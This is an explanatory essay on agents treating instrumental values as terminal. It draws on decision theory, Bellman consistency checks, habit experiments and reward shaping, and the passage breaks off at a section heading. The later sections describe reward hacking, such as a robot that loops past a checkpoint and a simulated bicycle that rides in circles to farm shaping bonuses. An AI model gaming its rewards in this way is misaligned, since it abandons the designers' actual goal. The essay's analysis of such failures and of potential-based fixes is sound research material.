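# Whether Agents Can Treat Derived Values as Terminal Without Incoherence

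## What it means to treat a derived value as terminal

A terminal value, which philosophers also call a final end, is something an agent wants for its own sake. A derived value, or instrumental value, is the worth a thing has for an agent because it leads to something else the agent wants. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. According to *Intrinsic values*, a philosophy teaching page from the University of Hong Kong, one object can have both kinds of worth at once. A violinist may play for the fee and also love playing. Working out derived values again at every choice takes effort, so agents often fix them and act on them as though they were terminal. This is sometimes harmless, but it may leave an agent with contradictory preferences or make it worse at getting what it originally wanted.

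Money is the usual example. Dana, a freelance translator, does not want money for its own sake. A client offers her €120 for an evening's work. To decide strictly by what she wants, she would have to work out what the €120 will eventually buy, how likely each purchase is and how much good it will do her, and then compare all that with an evening at home. Nobody does this. She values the €120 directly and compares it with the evening at home. In an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, suggests why this shortcut works as often as it does. He argues that, to a first approximation, money measures relative caring, so if you would pay five dollars for a burrito, you care more about the burrito than about anything you would refuse to spend five dollars on.

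In 2012, commenters on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality, argued over treating derived values as terminal. One side held that derived values are only subgoals that arise while an agent is planning. Putting them in the agent's utility function, the formula that scores how good each possible outcome is, would therefore be a type error, a programmer's term for supplying one kind of data where another is required. The other side replied that an agent with limited computing power cannot consider everything it might buy with money, so pretending to value money terminally is a sensible approximation. The first side then conceded that an approximation need not be a type error, but maintained that mistaking it for the thing it approximates is one. That conclusion is reasonable, but it leaves open what the mistake would look like in practice. Dana acts as if money mattered in itself,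 and an observer would find it hard to tell whether she is making this mistake.

### Utility and expected utility

Yudkowsky had made the type-error charge five years earlier, in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). He builds an ideal decision-maker from four parts: a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a utility function that gives each outcome a number, and a probability function that gives the chance of each outcome under each action. The expected utility of an action *a* is then a weighted sum over all the outcomes *o*:

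EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. In one example, your sister has pneumonia, and her survival has utility 1 and her death utility 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if you give her penicillin and 0.3 if you don't. Giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and withholding it has 0.3, so you give it.

The utility function assigns no value to penicillin. The 0.9 is the value of giving it, which depends on beliefs about what the drug does. If you came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, the 0.9 would drop but the utility function would not change. Both quantities are real numbers, but Yudkowsky remarks that wind speeds and temperatures are too, and they are still different things. He applies the distinction to a philosopher who claims that a mother cares only about her own happiness. When given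 the example of a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher appeals instead to the importance she attached to that decision. This changes the claim from one about which outcomes she values to one about how she ranks her actions.

In this bare version there are no derived values, because actions lead straight to outcomes. They return once the agent represents the chain of causes. Suppose some state B leads to C however the agent got to B. An agent that wants C can then plan backwards, looking for a B that leads to C and then for an action that leads to B. This gives B derived value. Yudkowsky regards this value as purely an aid to computation, which the agent should discard wherever B does not lead to C. For example, someone who wants to drive to the supermarket for chocolate wants to get into the car, but would not tear off the door with a steam shovel to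 do so.

This is hard to fault as an account of an ideal agent, but it is less secure as a rule about what may go into a utility function that somebody actually writes down, because the list of outcomes has to stop somewhere. Your sister's recovery has consequences too. Yudkowsky deals with these by treating everything that follows as part of a single outcome, which is possible only in theory. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) is the classic statement of expected utility theory, recognized the difficulty. He distinguished the "grand decision", in which a person settles how to live, from the "small worlds" in which people really choose. Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, quotes a letter in which Savage admits that the consequences in his own example are not ultimate. An ultimate analysis, Savage adds, "probably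 ... does not exist and certainly threatens to be" cumbersome. Decision analysts have met the same problem in practice. According to a summary of Ralph Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking*, what is an end in one framing of a decision is a means in another.

So including money in her utility function doesn't prove that Dana is confused. Almost any utility function small enough to use will include something she values for the sake of something else. Whether she is confused depends more on how she treats that value once she has included it.

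### Three features that come apart

"Treating a derived value as terminal" can mean that the agent does not re-derive the value when making a choice, that the agent keeps the value after the reason for it lapses, or that the agent gives the value weight in its own right when making trade-offs. An agent can do any one of these without the others, though people tend to conflate them.

An agent can rely on a derived value without re-deriving it each time, yet still drop it when the reason for it is gone. In Yudkowsky's example, a shopper on the way to buy chocolate pockets the car keys without going back over the whole plan. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, the shopper takes the keys out again. Much of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, stores earlier results in a similar way. It keeps them in a value function,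 a table or formula that gives the best total reward the agent can expect from each situation onward.

Persistence can also occur by itself. A man began carrying cash because the village shop didn't take cards. The shop takes them now. Some mornings he asks himself what the cash is for, finds no answer and puts it in his wallet anyway. He would leave it at home if carrying it were any trouble. The habit persists even though he has re-derived its value as zero and gives up nothing for it.

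A derived value can count in its own right in two ways. It can stand in for the ends it serves, as Dana's €120 stands in for whatever she will buy. Decision analysts call such a stand-in a proxy attribute, which *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987) defines as an indirect measure of an ultimate decision objective. The agent can also count the derived value on top of those ends, but then it counts the same good twice. Arbital's online reference entry *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* explains that a terminal value attaches to an event and stands whatever happens later, whereas the event's derived value depends on its future. Adding up the derived values along a chain of causes therefore gives no meaningful total.

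An article in JPT, the petroleum engineers' trade journal, applies the point to pipelines. Fewer accidents mean fewer deaths, less environmental damage and more time in operation, which lowers repair costs and raises revenue. An operator who scores a design on accidents and also on those consequences has counted the accidents twice. Suppose each accident costs the equivalent of €5 million, including deaths, damage and lost revenue. Design A prevents two accidents, a gain of €10 million. Design B prevents none but costs €12 million less to build, so B is better. If the operator also scores accidents separately, at €5 million each, A's gain rises to €20 million and A wins. This double counting distorts the choice even if the analyst recalculates the cost of accidents each time and would drop the separate score once the pipeline closed and the reason for it was gone.

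Treating a derived value as terminal may also remove the restraints that came with it. *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the example of a baker who wants nothing except one chocolate cake and has run out of cocoa. Getting cocoa is a derived goal, with the tacit conditions that the baker not smash the eggs or wreck the oven on the way, because the cake needs those too. If the baker wanted cocoa for its own sake, that goal would include no reason to spare the eggs.

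### Money pumps and dominated choices

Decision theorists treat vulnerability to a money pump as a standard sign that something has gone wrong with an agent's preferences. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns it to its starting point with less money.

Derived values can produce circular preferences even when each value is sensible. Suppose Dana is choosing among three bicycles and wants a light frame, a sturdy frame and good brakes, all for the sake of a pleasant ride to work. Red is the lightest, then Blue, then Green. Blue is the sturdiest, then Green, then Red. Green has the best brakes, then Red, then Blue. Between any two bicycles, Dana prefers the one that is better on more of the three points. She therefore prefers Red to Blue for its lightness and brakes, Blue to Green for its lightness and sturdiness, and Green to Red for its sturdiness and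 brakes.

She starts with Green. A dealer offers her Blue for Green plus €1, and she accepts because she prefers Blue. She then pays €1 to trade Blue for Red, and another €1 to trade Red for Green. She now has her original bicycle and €3 less, and her preferences would lead her to accept the same trades again. Each of her three derived values was a reasonable guide to a pleasant ride, but the way she combined them made her preferences circular. Giving each bicycle a single overall score would have prevented this, because if Red scores above Blue and Blue above Green, Red must score above Green. This would hold even if the scores were very inaccurate. Philosophers dispute how much such a cycle of trades, called a money pump, proves about an agent that would notice the trick and stop trading.

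The other sign is a dominated choice, one that does worse than an available alternative however things turn out. Dana used to shop where the till gave loyalty points, because she could exchange them for groceries. The scheme has closed for good and the points now buy nothing, but she still likes collecting them, and she pays €20 for a basket that costs €18 next door. Whatever happens afterwards, she is €2 worse off. Her choice is dominated when judged by her original ends (the terminal values from which she first worked out the worth of points), but not when judged by a ranking in which the points themselves count for more than €2, since she then prefers the €20 basket.

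### Three tests

Anyone who calls an agent incoherent therefore needs to specify which standard they mean. Three standards are worth distinguishing, because the same agent can be coherent by one and incoherent by another.

Internal consistency concerns only the agent's operative preferences, the ranking that its choices express at the time, whatever its origin. An agent fails only if these preferences contradict one another, as Dana's did over the bicycles. The classic result here is Savage's theorem, which Gaifman and Liu (2017) describe in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain postulates, they determine a set of probabilities and a set of utilities such that the agent ranks its options by expected utility. The theorem applies however the agent came to have those preferences. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment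 from Treating Means as Ends*, give an example in which a choice alone does not reveal the reason for it. Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, but she may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health.

Consistency also does not require an agent to keep the end it started with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* discusses a ruler who intends to stay in power, believes he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival, and does not intend to kill him. On one widely discussed reading of the coherence requirement, he can satisfy it by intending to kill his rival, giving up the belief, or giving up his intention to stay in power. Critics object that these options are not equally rational, but abandoning the end would still make him consistent.

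A derived value has fidelity if acting on it serves the original ends about as well as calculating afresh would. It is stable under reflection if the agent would keep it after seeing where it came from.

An agent can be consistent and still be unfaithful to its own ends. Suppose that some years ago, when Dana was in debt, she worked out that an evening at home was worth €100 to her. She has used that rate ever since, selling evenings only for more than €100. The debt is now gone and her daughter is four, so if she redid the calculation, an evening would be worth €300. Her preferences don't conflict, and nobody can use her as a money pump, because she buys and sells evenings at the same rate. A dealer who bought an evening from her for €101 and sold it back for €99 would lose €2. But judged by her original ends, she loses the equivalent of €180 each time she sells an evening for €120, or €7,200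 a year if she sells forty.

Marklund and colleagues construct an example with three situations, one of which is an end and another a means to it that is slightly unpleasant in itself. Under the conditions they set, an agent that receives even a little credit for being at the means will stay there permanently, which is the worst available result by the original ends. The agent maximises a single fixed score throughout, so it would pass a check for internal consistency.

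Whether Dana would keep her rate on reflection depends on facts about her that the calculations leave out. If she is reminded of the debt, she may drop the rate that same afternoon. Or she may find that over the years she has come to enjoy earning for its own sake. Earning, which began as a means, would then be a new end for her, and €300 would no longer be the right figure.

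## Looking up stored values instead of recalculating them

Dana's old rate of €100 for an evening at home is a stored value, which she looks up instead of recalculating. Dynamic programming is a family of methods for solving long decision problems by working backwards from the end. Researchers in this field have proved when looking up a value is as good as calculating it, and have proved a limit on how much an agent can lose when its stored values are wrong.

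### The value function and the Bellman equation

The simplest case is an agent that moves from one situation to another for a fixed number of steps *T* and cares only about where it ends up. Let U(*s*) be the utility of ending in situation *s*. The value V(*s*, *t*) is the best final utility the agent can still reach if it is in *s* at step *t*. Two lines define it:

V(*s*, *T*) = U(*s*)

V(*s*, *t*) = the largest V(*s′*, *t* + 1) among the situations *s′* that the agent can reach from *s* in one step

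The second line is a Bellman equation, which relates the value of each situation to the values of its immediate successors. The final utilities appear only in the first line.

*Coherence of Caches and Agents* (Wentworth, 2024) illustrates this with a game. A player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. On each turn she can double the number if it is divisible by 5, add 2, subtract 1, or apply a rule that halves an even number and turns an odd number *n* into 3*n* + 1. A move that would take her outside the range does nothing. Each number has an arbitrary score, and only the score of her final number counts.

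With four moves and ten turns, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences to try from each starting number. Working backwards takes far less calculation. The player first writes down the scores, then finds the value of every number with one turn left, then with two turns left, and so on. This takes 1,000 entries, each the largest of four she already has. From 23, for example, the four moves lead to 23 (the first move does nothing because 23 is not divisible by 5), 25, 22 and 70. Her entry for 23 at turn 5 is the largest of the entries for those four numbers at turn 6.

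Once the table is complete, she can play perfectly by looking one turn ahead and moving to the number with the highest entry. Her current number's entry equals the highest entry among the numbers she can move to, so this choice keeps the value she started with on every turn, and on the last turn that value is her score. She doesn't need to remember the scores or even know that they exist. She can treat the value of the next number as if it were all she wanted without lowering her score.

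Most problems also have payoffs along the way and some uncertainty about what each action will lead to. The Bellman equation then becomes:

V(*s*) = the largest, over actions *a*, of R(*s*, *a*) + *g* × Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × V(*s′*)

R(*s*, *a*) is the expected payoff from taking action *a* in situation *s*, and P gives the chance of each next situation. The discount factor *g*, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later payoffs count for less. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) calls an agent greedy if it always takes the action that has the highest value under this formula. A greedy agent with the true value function is optimal.

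### Corrupted stores and stale ones

An agent can sometimes detect an error in stored values without redoing the whole calculation. Wentworth's first example is the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...), in which each number is the sum of the two before it. If something overwrites the stored 8 with 11, the agent can tell from 3, 5 and 11 alone that one of them is wrong, because 3 + 5 is not 11.

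Each Bellman equation provides a local check of the same kind. Suppose an agent at A can go to B, which leads to an outcome worth 8, or to C, which leads to an outcome worth 5. The correct entries are 8 for B, 5 for C and 8 for A, since A's entry must equal the larger of the other two. If C's entry is corrupted to 9, the agent goes to C and gets 5 instead of 8. The checks at C and A both fail, because C's entry no longer matches the 5 it leads to and A's entry of 8 no longer equals the larger of 8 and 9.

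If the error had raised C only to 7, C's check would still have failed, but A's would have passed, and the agent would have gone to B and lost nothing. An error is harmful only when it reverses a ranking in a situation the agent reaches.

A store can also be wrong because the world or the agent has changed since the calculation. Suppose the entry for C is 5 again, but the agent has stopped caring much about the outcome behind B, which is now worth only 1 to it. If the store isn't updated, the entries are still 8, 8 and 5, and A's entry still equals the larger of the other two. The agent goes to B, gets 1 and misses the 5 behind C.

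| Store | Entries for A, B and C | What B and C lead to | Agent goes to | Agent gets | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 8, 8, 5 | 8, 5 | B | 8 | 8 |
| Corrupted | 8, 8, 9 | 8, 5 | C | 5 | 8 |
| Stale | 8, 8, 5 | 1, 5 | B | 1 | 5 |

The stale store is harder to catch because its entries agree with one another, so comparing them can't reveal the fault. They are exactly the entries that an agent with the old end ought to have. To find the fault, the agent has to compare B's entry with a fresh judgement of what B leads to, which is the step it was trying to avoid by storing the value. Dana's €100 is stale in this way, since it is internally consistent but fails the test of fidelity.

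Wentworth thinks that people's stored values go wrong often, because we pick them up from others as well as from experience. Someone hears that broccoli is healthy and comes to value broccoli. Someone else hears that spreading a certain message is very important, and comes to value that, whether or not it serves anything they want. (Values planted by other people raise problems of their own, which come later.)

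### What a failed check proves

Wentworth concludes that the local checks are a property of the environment and not of the agent's goals. In the number game, the entry for 23 at turn 5 must equal the largest of the same four entries whether the player wants high numbers, low numbers or primes. An outsider who knows the rules but not which numbers score well can therefore test the player's table.

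Wentworth argues that if a check fails, the system does not maximise any utility function over end states. This is right about the stored values. In the corrupted example, no outcomes behind B and C could make 8, 8 and 9 the correct entries for A, B and C, because A's entry would have to be 9. But the agent's behaviour may still be coherent. An agent that goes from A to C acts as it would if it preferred the outcome behind C. If C's entry were 7 instead, it would still be wrong, but the agent's behaviour would be optimal for the original ends.

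We can show that the behaviour itself is incoherent only if the agent's choices constrain each other, and Wentworth considers such choices next. Suppose an agent that holds a cookie at the first step always moves to a carrot, even though it could keep the cookie. If it starts with a carrot, it moves to a pizza, and if it starts with a pizza, it moves to a cookie. If each choice reflects a strict preference, the preferences form a circle, like Dana's preferences about bicycles, and no value function fits them. If the agent may break ties as it likes, a value function can fit the choices, but only by giving the three foods equal value, which rules out any end that distinguishes between them.

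The argument works because an agent can reach the carrot from more than one starting point. A commenter on Wentworth's post points out that this never happens in some environments. If paths branch and never rejoin, as with A, B and C, any fixed pattern of choices will fit some value function. The commenter's example is a language model, a program that writes text piece by piece. If each situation is the whole text so far, no two routes lead to the same text, so every language model counts as coherent. The commenter reasonably finds this unsatisfying, since we learn little from a test that nothing can fail.

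The phrase "over end states" adds a further restriction. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) restate Wentworth's criterion as requiring that some value function fit the behaviour and satisfy the Bellman equations with zero payoff along the way. If payoffs along the way were allowed, any store could be made to pass by choosing a suitable payoff for each step. In the corrupted store, with entries 8, 8 and 9, suppose the agent gains 4 for the step from C to its outcome and loses 1 for any step out of A. Then C is worth 5 + 4 = 9 and A is worth 9 − 1 = 8, so every check passes and going to C is the best choice. Wentworth excludes such payoffs for this reason, remarking that short-term utility of this sort is consistent even with the behaviour of a rock.

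Steven Byrnes objects in a comment that this leaves out many possibilities between the rock and the single-minded pursuer of a distant outcome. His example is Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants always to act with honour and integrity, so he may turn down the quickest way to pay what he owes. That is a mistake if he is judged only by where he ends up, but he has done what he wanted. Byrnes adds that things can be pleasant or unpleasant right now, and that people learn their values together with a flawed and incomplete picture of the world.

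The objection succeeds against using the end-state test on people, or on any agent whose concerns are unknown. It does not make the checks useless. If Bob can state beforehand how much he would give up to avoid a dishonest step, that amount goes into the Bellman equation as a payoff, and his stored values can fail the check again. The emptiness comes from choosing the payoffs afterwards to fit whatever he did. An outsider who sees only the behaviour can't always distinguish a corrupted store from a scruple. (What happens when an agent gets credit for its means, and did not start out caring about them, is the subject of the next section.)

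### How much a wrong store can cost

Wentworth's argument covers neither chance nor approximation, though he expects it to weaken gracefully. Real stored values are nearly always approximate, and in the early 1990s it was a live worry that small errors in them might lead to arbitrarily bad performance. Singh and Yee, tightening a result by Dimitri Bertsekas, showed that they can't. If every stored value is within *e* of the true one, a greedy agent loses at most

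2*ge* / (1 − *g*)

compared with an optimal agent, counting all discounted payoffs from the present onward. For *g* = 0.9 and *e* = 1 the limit is 1.8 / 0.1 = 18.

Let L be the agent's loss in the situation where that loss is greatest. There, the agent picks *b* although *a* is best, so *b* must look at least as good by its stored values. Those values are for the next situation, so an error of *e* in them changes the estimate for each action by at most *ge*. At worst the agent undervalues *a* by *ge* and overvalues *b* by *ge*, so *b* is worse than *a* by at most 2*ge* if the agent plays perfectly afterwards. Its later mistakes can lose it at most L from the next situation onward, which counts for *g*L today. So L is at most 2*ge* + *g*L, and rearranging gives the bound.

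Whether a loss of 18 is large depends on how much the agent can earn. If it can earn between 0 and 10 at each step, then with *g* = 0.9 its total can be as high as 100, and 18 is under a fifth of that. If it can earn at most 1 a step, its total can never exceed 10, so a limit of 18 guarantees nothing. Singh and Yee suggest reading the bound as a loss per step of about twice the error in the stored values. That loss accumulates, so for a more patient agent with *g* = 0.99, the same error of 1 gives a limit of 198.

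The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and an environment whose rules stay the same. The agent must know the payoffs and the probability of each next situation exactly, and must always choose greedily. Most importantly, the error must be at most *e* in every situation, not just on average, because the agent could return again and again to one badly overvalued situation. Some of these conditions can be relaxed. If the agent's estimates of immediate payoffs are also off by up to *d*, the limit rises to (2*ge* + 2*d*) / (1 − *g*), which is 28 in the example when *d* = 0.5. In Q-learning, the agent stores a value for each action in each situation and doesn't need to know where the actions lead. The limit is then 2*e* / (1 − *g*), or 20 in the example.

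The agent cannot measure *e* directly, because *e* is the distance from the true value function, which it does not know. It can use the local checks to bound *e* instead. Let *m* be the largest amount by which any entry fails its Bellman equation. Then *e* is at most *m* / (1 − *g*), and the loss is at most 2*gm* / (1 − *g*)². With *g* = 0.9, an agent whose entries all pass to within 0.1 has values within 1 of the truth and loses no more than 18. *Upper bounds on policy loss*, a set of course notes that restates these results, calls this the more practical version and says the original bound is probably loose.

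So a store with small failures throughout can still have high fidelity. The guarantee holds only if the agent runs the checks with its current payoffs. If it checks a stale store against the payoffs it remembers, it will find no failures and wrongly calculate that its loss is zero.

Singh and Yee also warn that a small loss in discounted payoff need not mean that the agent has nearly succeeded. Suppose its only aim is to reach a goal worth 100, ten steps away, and *g* is 0.5. The goal's discounted value is 100 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1, so an agent that never reaches it loses only about 0.1. Stored values all within 0.05 of the true values would satisfy the theorem but could still leave the agent wandering forever.

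### Rats that press for food they no longer want

Psychologists can test fairly directly whether an animal is acting on a stale value. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the test, which Adams and Dickinson introduced in 1981. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them in its home cage or by making it ill after it eats them. Finally, they return the rat to the lever and count how often it presses.

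No pellets arrive during this last stage, because if they did, the rat could learn from them that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. Without pellets, the rat has a reason to press less only if it connects the lever with the pellets and the pellets with what it currently wants.

After moderate training, rats press less for devalued food than for food they still want. Adams reported in 1982 that after extensive training, they keep pressing for the devalued food. In the earlier example's terms, the entry for B has stayed the same even though what lies behind B is now worth less. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* gives the standard explanation. Looking up values in a table takes little computation because it involves no model of the world, but without a model, the entries change only when the animal directly experiences the consequences of its actions.

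The rat loses little by its mistake, since it only presses a lever in an empty box and does not have to eat anything. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a derived value can outlast its reason, but weak evidence about how much an animal will give up for it.

Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed an explanation in 2005 for why longer training makes the difference. In their model, the brain evaluates actions both by planning and by looking up stored values, and the method whose estimate is less uncertain takes control, as *Hierarchical Action Control* explains. *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference* adds that planning is generally less uncertain in early trials and stored values are in later ones. On this account, it is reasonable for a well-trained rat to trust its stored values, which have been reliable for hundreds of presses. But its confidence comes from past training,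 and nothing in the test box has yet contradicted those values.

Another possibility is that the overtrained rat isn't using a value at all. De Wit and colleagues define a habit as a response that the surroundings trigger automatically, and a mere link between a cue and a movement has no value attached to it. Alternatively, the brain may plan with whole sequences of actions that practice has chained together, so that a sequence runs to the end once it starts. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, ran two experiments with people that distinguish action sequences from stored values, and found evidence that people use both. Some of what looks like valuing a means for its own sake may therefore just be an automatic routine.

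An earlier paper, *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (Cushman and Morris, 2015), describes the behavior closest to treating a derived value as terminal. Cushman and Morris studied a combination of habit and planning, usually seen as opposites, in which habit picks the goal and planning works out how to reach it. Their experiments indicate that past reward influences which goals people choose. For example, a man who always goes to the same café on his way to work may plan an elaborate detour when the road is closed, without asking whether he wants coffee today. Skipping that question spares him the hardest part of the calculation. It also means that he can plan intelligently in pursuit of an outdated value, whereas a rat pressing a lever out of habit does no such planning.

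### Attempts to produce the same effect in people

For years, only one experiment, by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009, had shown that longer training makes people insensitive to a change in an outcome's value. Thirty-one people learned to press keys for M&M's or Fritos when they saw certain patterns on a screen. One group trained for one day and the other for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant. When they resumed the task, the three-day group reduced their key presses for that snack less than the one-day group did.

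De Wit and colleagues tried and failed five times between 2011 and 2016 to get a result of this kind. In the first two experiments, people pressed a pedal to avoid an electric shock or a loud noise, and the experimenters then removed the electrode from one wrist or the earpiece from one ear. In the third, people earned coins in several currencies, and a "stock market crash" gave some of the currencies negative value. The last two followed Tricomi's procedure closely, except that participants were not in a brain scanner.

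| Experiment | People | What they worked for | Training compared | Bayes factor against an effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 74 | Avoiding a shock | 2 or 33 trials per cue | 1.77 |
| 1B | 72 | Avoiding a noise | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | 0.71 |
| 2 | 43 | Coins | 32 or 160 trials per cue | 4.04 |
| 3A | 64 | Snacks (New York) | 1 day or 3 days | 3.96 |
| 3B | 51 | Snacks (Amsterdam) | 1 day or 3 days | 3.71 |

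The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the results are if training makes no difference to people's sensitivity than if it does. A factor near 1 is uninformative, and one around 4 is moderate evidence of no difference. The results of Experiment 1B very slightly favor a difference, but the pattern doesn't support the theory, because the people with the most training adjusted as well as those with the least.

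People had considerable practice. In New York the three-day group made 8,642 presses on average, against 1,897 for the one-day group, and in Amsterdam 11,407 against 2,105. In every experiment people responded less for an outcome that had lost its value, but they did not stop completely. In Experiment 1A they cut their responses by 74 per cent on the side with no electrode and by 2 per cent on the other. In New York the rate for the unwanted snack fell by only 0.24 presses a second in the one-day group and 0.40 in the three-day group. In a speeded test at the end of the Amsterdam experiment, people were told to press only for the snack they preferred. They had 27 chances to press for each snack, and they pressed about 22 times for the one they wanted and fewer than 3 times for the other.

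De Wit and colleagues note that the remaining pointless responses, which were most marked in the two snack experiments, are consistent with habits, but that more training did not produce more of them. Three days may be too short, since a diary study they cite found that people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, with a range from 18 to 254. Healthy adults may also form habits but override them when they are paying attention. The procedure also differed from the original in small ways. In both snack experiments, the daily instructions included a reminder that people could stop pressing if they wanted no more food, whereas Tricomi's three-day group heard this only on the first day.

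These experiments apply only partly to someone like Dana, because the experimenters made the change obvious by removing the electrode in front of the participant or announcing the crash on the screen. People revise a stored value very well under those conditions, but nobody told Dana that her debt had stopped being a reason to work in the evenings.

Later results have been mixed. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) lists two more failures to repeat Tricomi's result, by Gera and colleagues and by Pool and colleagues, and then reports a success. Its participants trained with a phone game in daily life, and longer training made them less sensitive to a loss of value. But the more engaged players, who got more training and more rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed. An exploratory analysis also linked learning by stored values to goal-directed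 behaviour rather than habit, the opposite of what the standard account predicts. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used a different test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward, and it did not reveal habits.

Even the positive results need careful interpretation. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that experimenters will mistake goal-directed actions for habits if they don't reduce the outcome's value enough. Someone who keeps pressing for M&M's after eating a bowl of them may be relying on an outdated stored value, or may still want more.

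## Rewarding the means each time they are reached

A stored value is a forecast that an agent uses to choose its next step, and consulting it adds nothing to the agent's total reward. Rewards do add up, so if a designer gives the agent the value of a means as a reward, the agent can collect it again each time it returns to the means. It may then get more reward by returning repeatedly than by going on to the goal.

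Suppose a robot on a track has reached a checkpoint. One more step takes it over the finishing line, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. The robot can also take a two-step loop back to the checkpoint. With a discount factor *g* of 0.99, the checkpoint has a value of 10 in the value function. A lap of the loop only delays the reward and lowers its present value to 0.99² × 10, or about 9.8, so a robot that uses its stored values to choose finishes at once.

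The designer tries to speed up training by adding a reward of 1 for every arrival at the checkpoint. The robot receives nothing on the first step of each lap and 1 on the second, so circling forever is worth 0.99 + 0.99³ + 0.99⁵ + ... = 49.7, nearly five times as much as finishing. The best policy under the new rewards is therefore never to cross the line. A less patient robot with *g* = 0.9 would still finish, because circling would be worth only 4.7 to it. Circling becomes worth more than finishing at a *g* of about 0.95. An agent needs patience to pursue any distant end, but in this case patience also makes circling worth more than finishing.

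The circling robot is internally consistent but has no fidelity to the original end, because it never collects the 10.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known early case comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their program had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, quotes their account of what followed: the program rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. (Marklund and colleagues describe it as circling the goal, which is not what the quoted passage says.)

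If the goal is far away, a lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres takes the bicycle about 60 metres nearer to it, then about the same distance back. The program earned a reward for the first half of the lap and lost nothing for the second.

In Klassen's example, each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forward yields 2 and a step back yields −1, so an agent can gain 1 each time it steps forward and back, without limit. More generally, progress and retreat are equal on any closed loop, so a bonus that rewards progress and ignores retreat rewards half of all the movement on the loop. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) proves that, without discounting, the total from such a bonus grows in proportion to the number of laps.

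### Paying for the change instead of the visit

The cure is to charge the agent for losing ground as well as paying it for gaining ground. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general form. Let P be any function that gives each situation a score (P stands for potential, not probability). For each step from *s* to *s′*, the designer adds a bonus of

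*g* × P(*s′*) − P(*s*)

This leaves the best policy unchanged, because the bonuses cancel along any path. Suppose the agent passes through *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. Its discounted bonuses are

[*g*P(*s*₁) − P(*s*₀)] + *g*[*g*P(*s*₂) − P(*s*₁)] + *g*²[*g*P(*s*₃) − P(*s*₂)] + ...

The *g*P(*s*₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, the *g*²P(*s*₂) in the second cancels against the third, and so on. After *T* steps only *g*ᵀP(*s*_T) − P(*s*₀) remains. If P is bounded and *g* is below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero as *T* grows, leaving −P(*s*₀). The agent gets that amount whatever it does, so the bonus can't favour one policy over another.

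Suppose the checkpoint on the robot's track has a P of 1 and everything else has a P of 0. Leaving the checkpoint for the loop now gives a reward of −1, and returning to it gives 0.99, which is worth 0.9801 when discounted to the start of the lap. Each lap therefore has a value of −0.0199, and an endless series of laps has a total value of exactly −1. Crossing the finishing line also means leaving the checkpoint, so the value of finishing falls by 1, to 9. Finishing is still worth 10 more than circling, as it was before the designer added any bonus.

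*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single steps around a loop can still produce a bonus, as the robot's return to the checkpoint does. This corrects the common overstatement that a loop generates no bonuses at all. The guarantee concerns the discounted total of the bonuses.

When a run ends, the leftover term *g*ᵀP(*s*_T) has no time to shrink, but setting P to zero at every ending is enough to fix this. Suppose the designer instead gave a P of 20 to a ditch beside the checkpoint, and driving into the ditch ended the run. The robot would gain 0.99 × 20 − 1 = 18.8 by driving into it, compared with 9 for finishing.

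Klassen's slides derive the same result from the Bellman equation. Subtracting P(*s*) from the value of every action in situation *s* turns the Bellman equation for the old rewards into the one for the new rewards. Every action in *s* loses the same amount, so the order of the actions and the gaps between their values stay the same. A policy that was nearly the best therefore remains nearly the best.

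Ng and colleagues also show that the condition is necessary in a limited sense. Unless it only multiplies all rewards by a positive number, a bonus of any other form changes the best policy in some environment, though not necessarily in every one. For example, a reward of 1 for each arrival at the checkpoint is harmless if the track has no way back to it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes to the rewards that preserve the best policies in a given task. A designer who knows the environment well therefore has more freedom than the 1999 condition suggests, but one who doesn't would be unwise to use that freedom.

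### When the bonus is the true value

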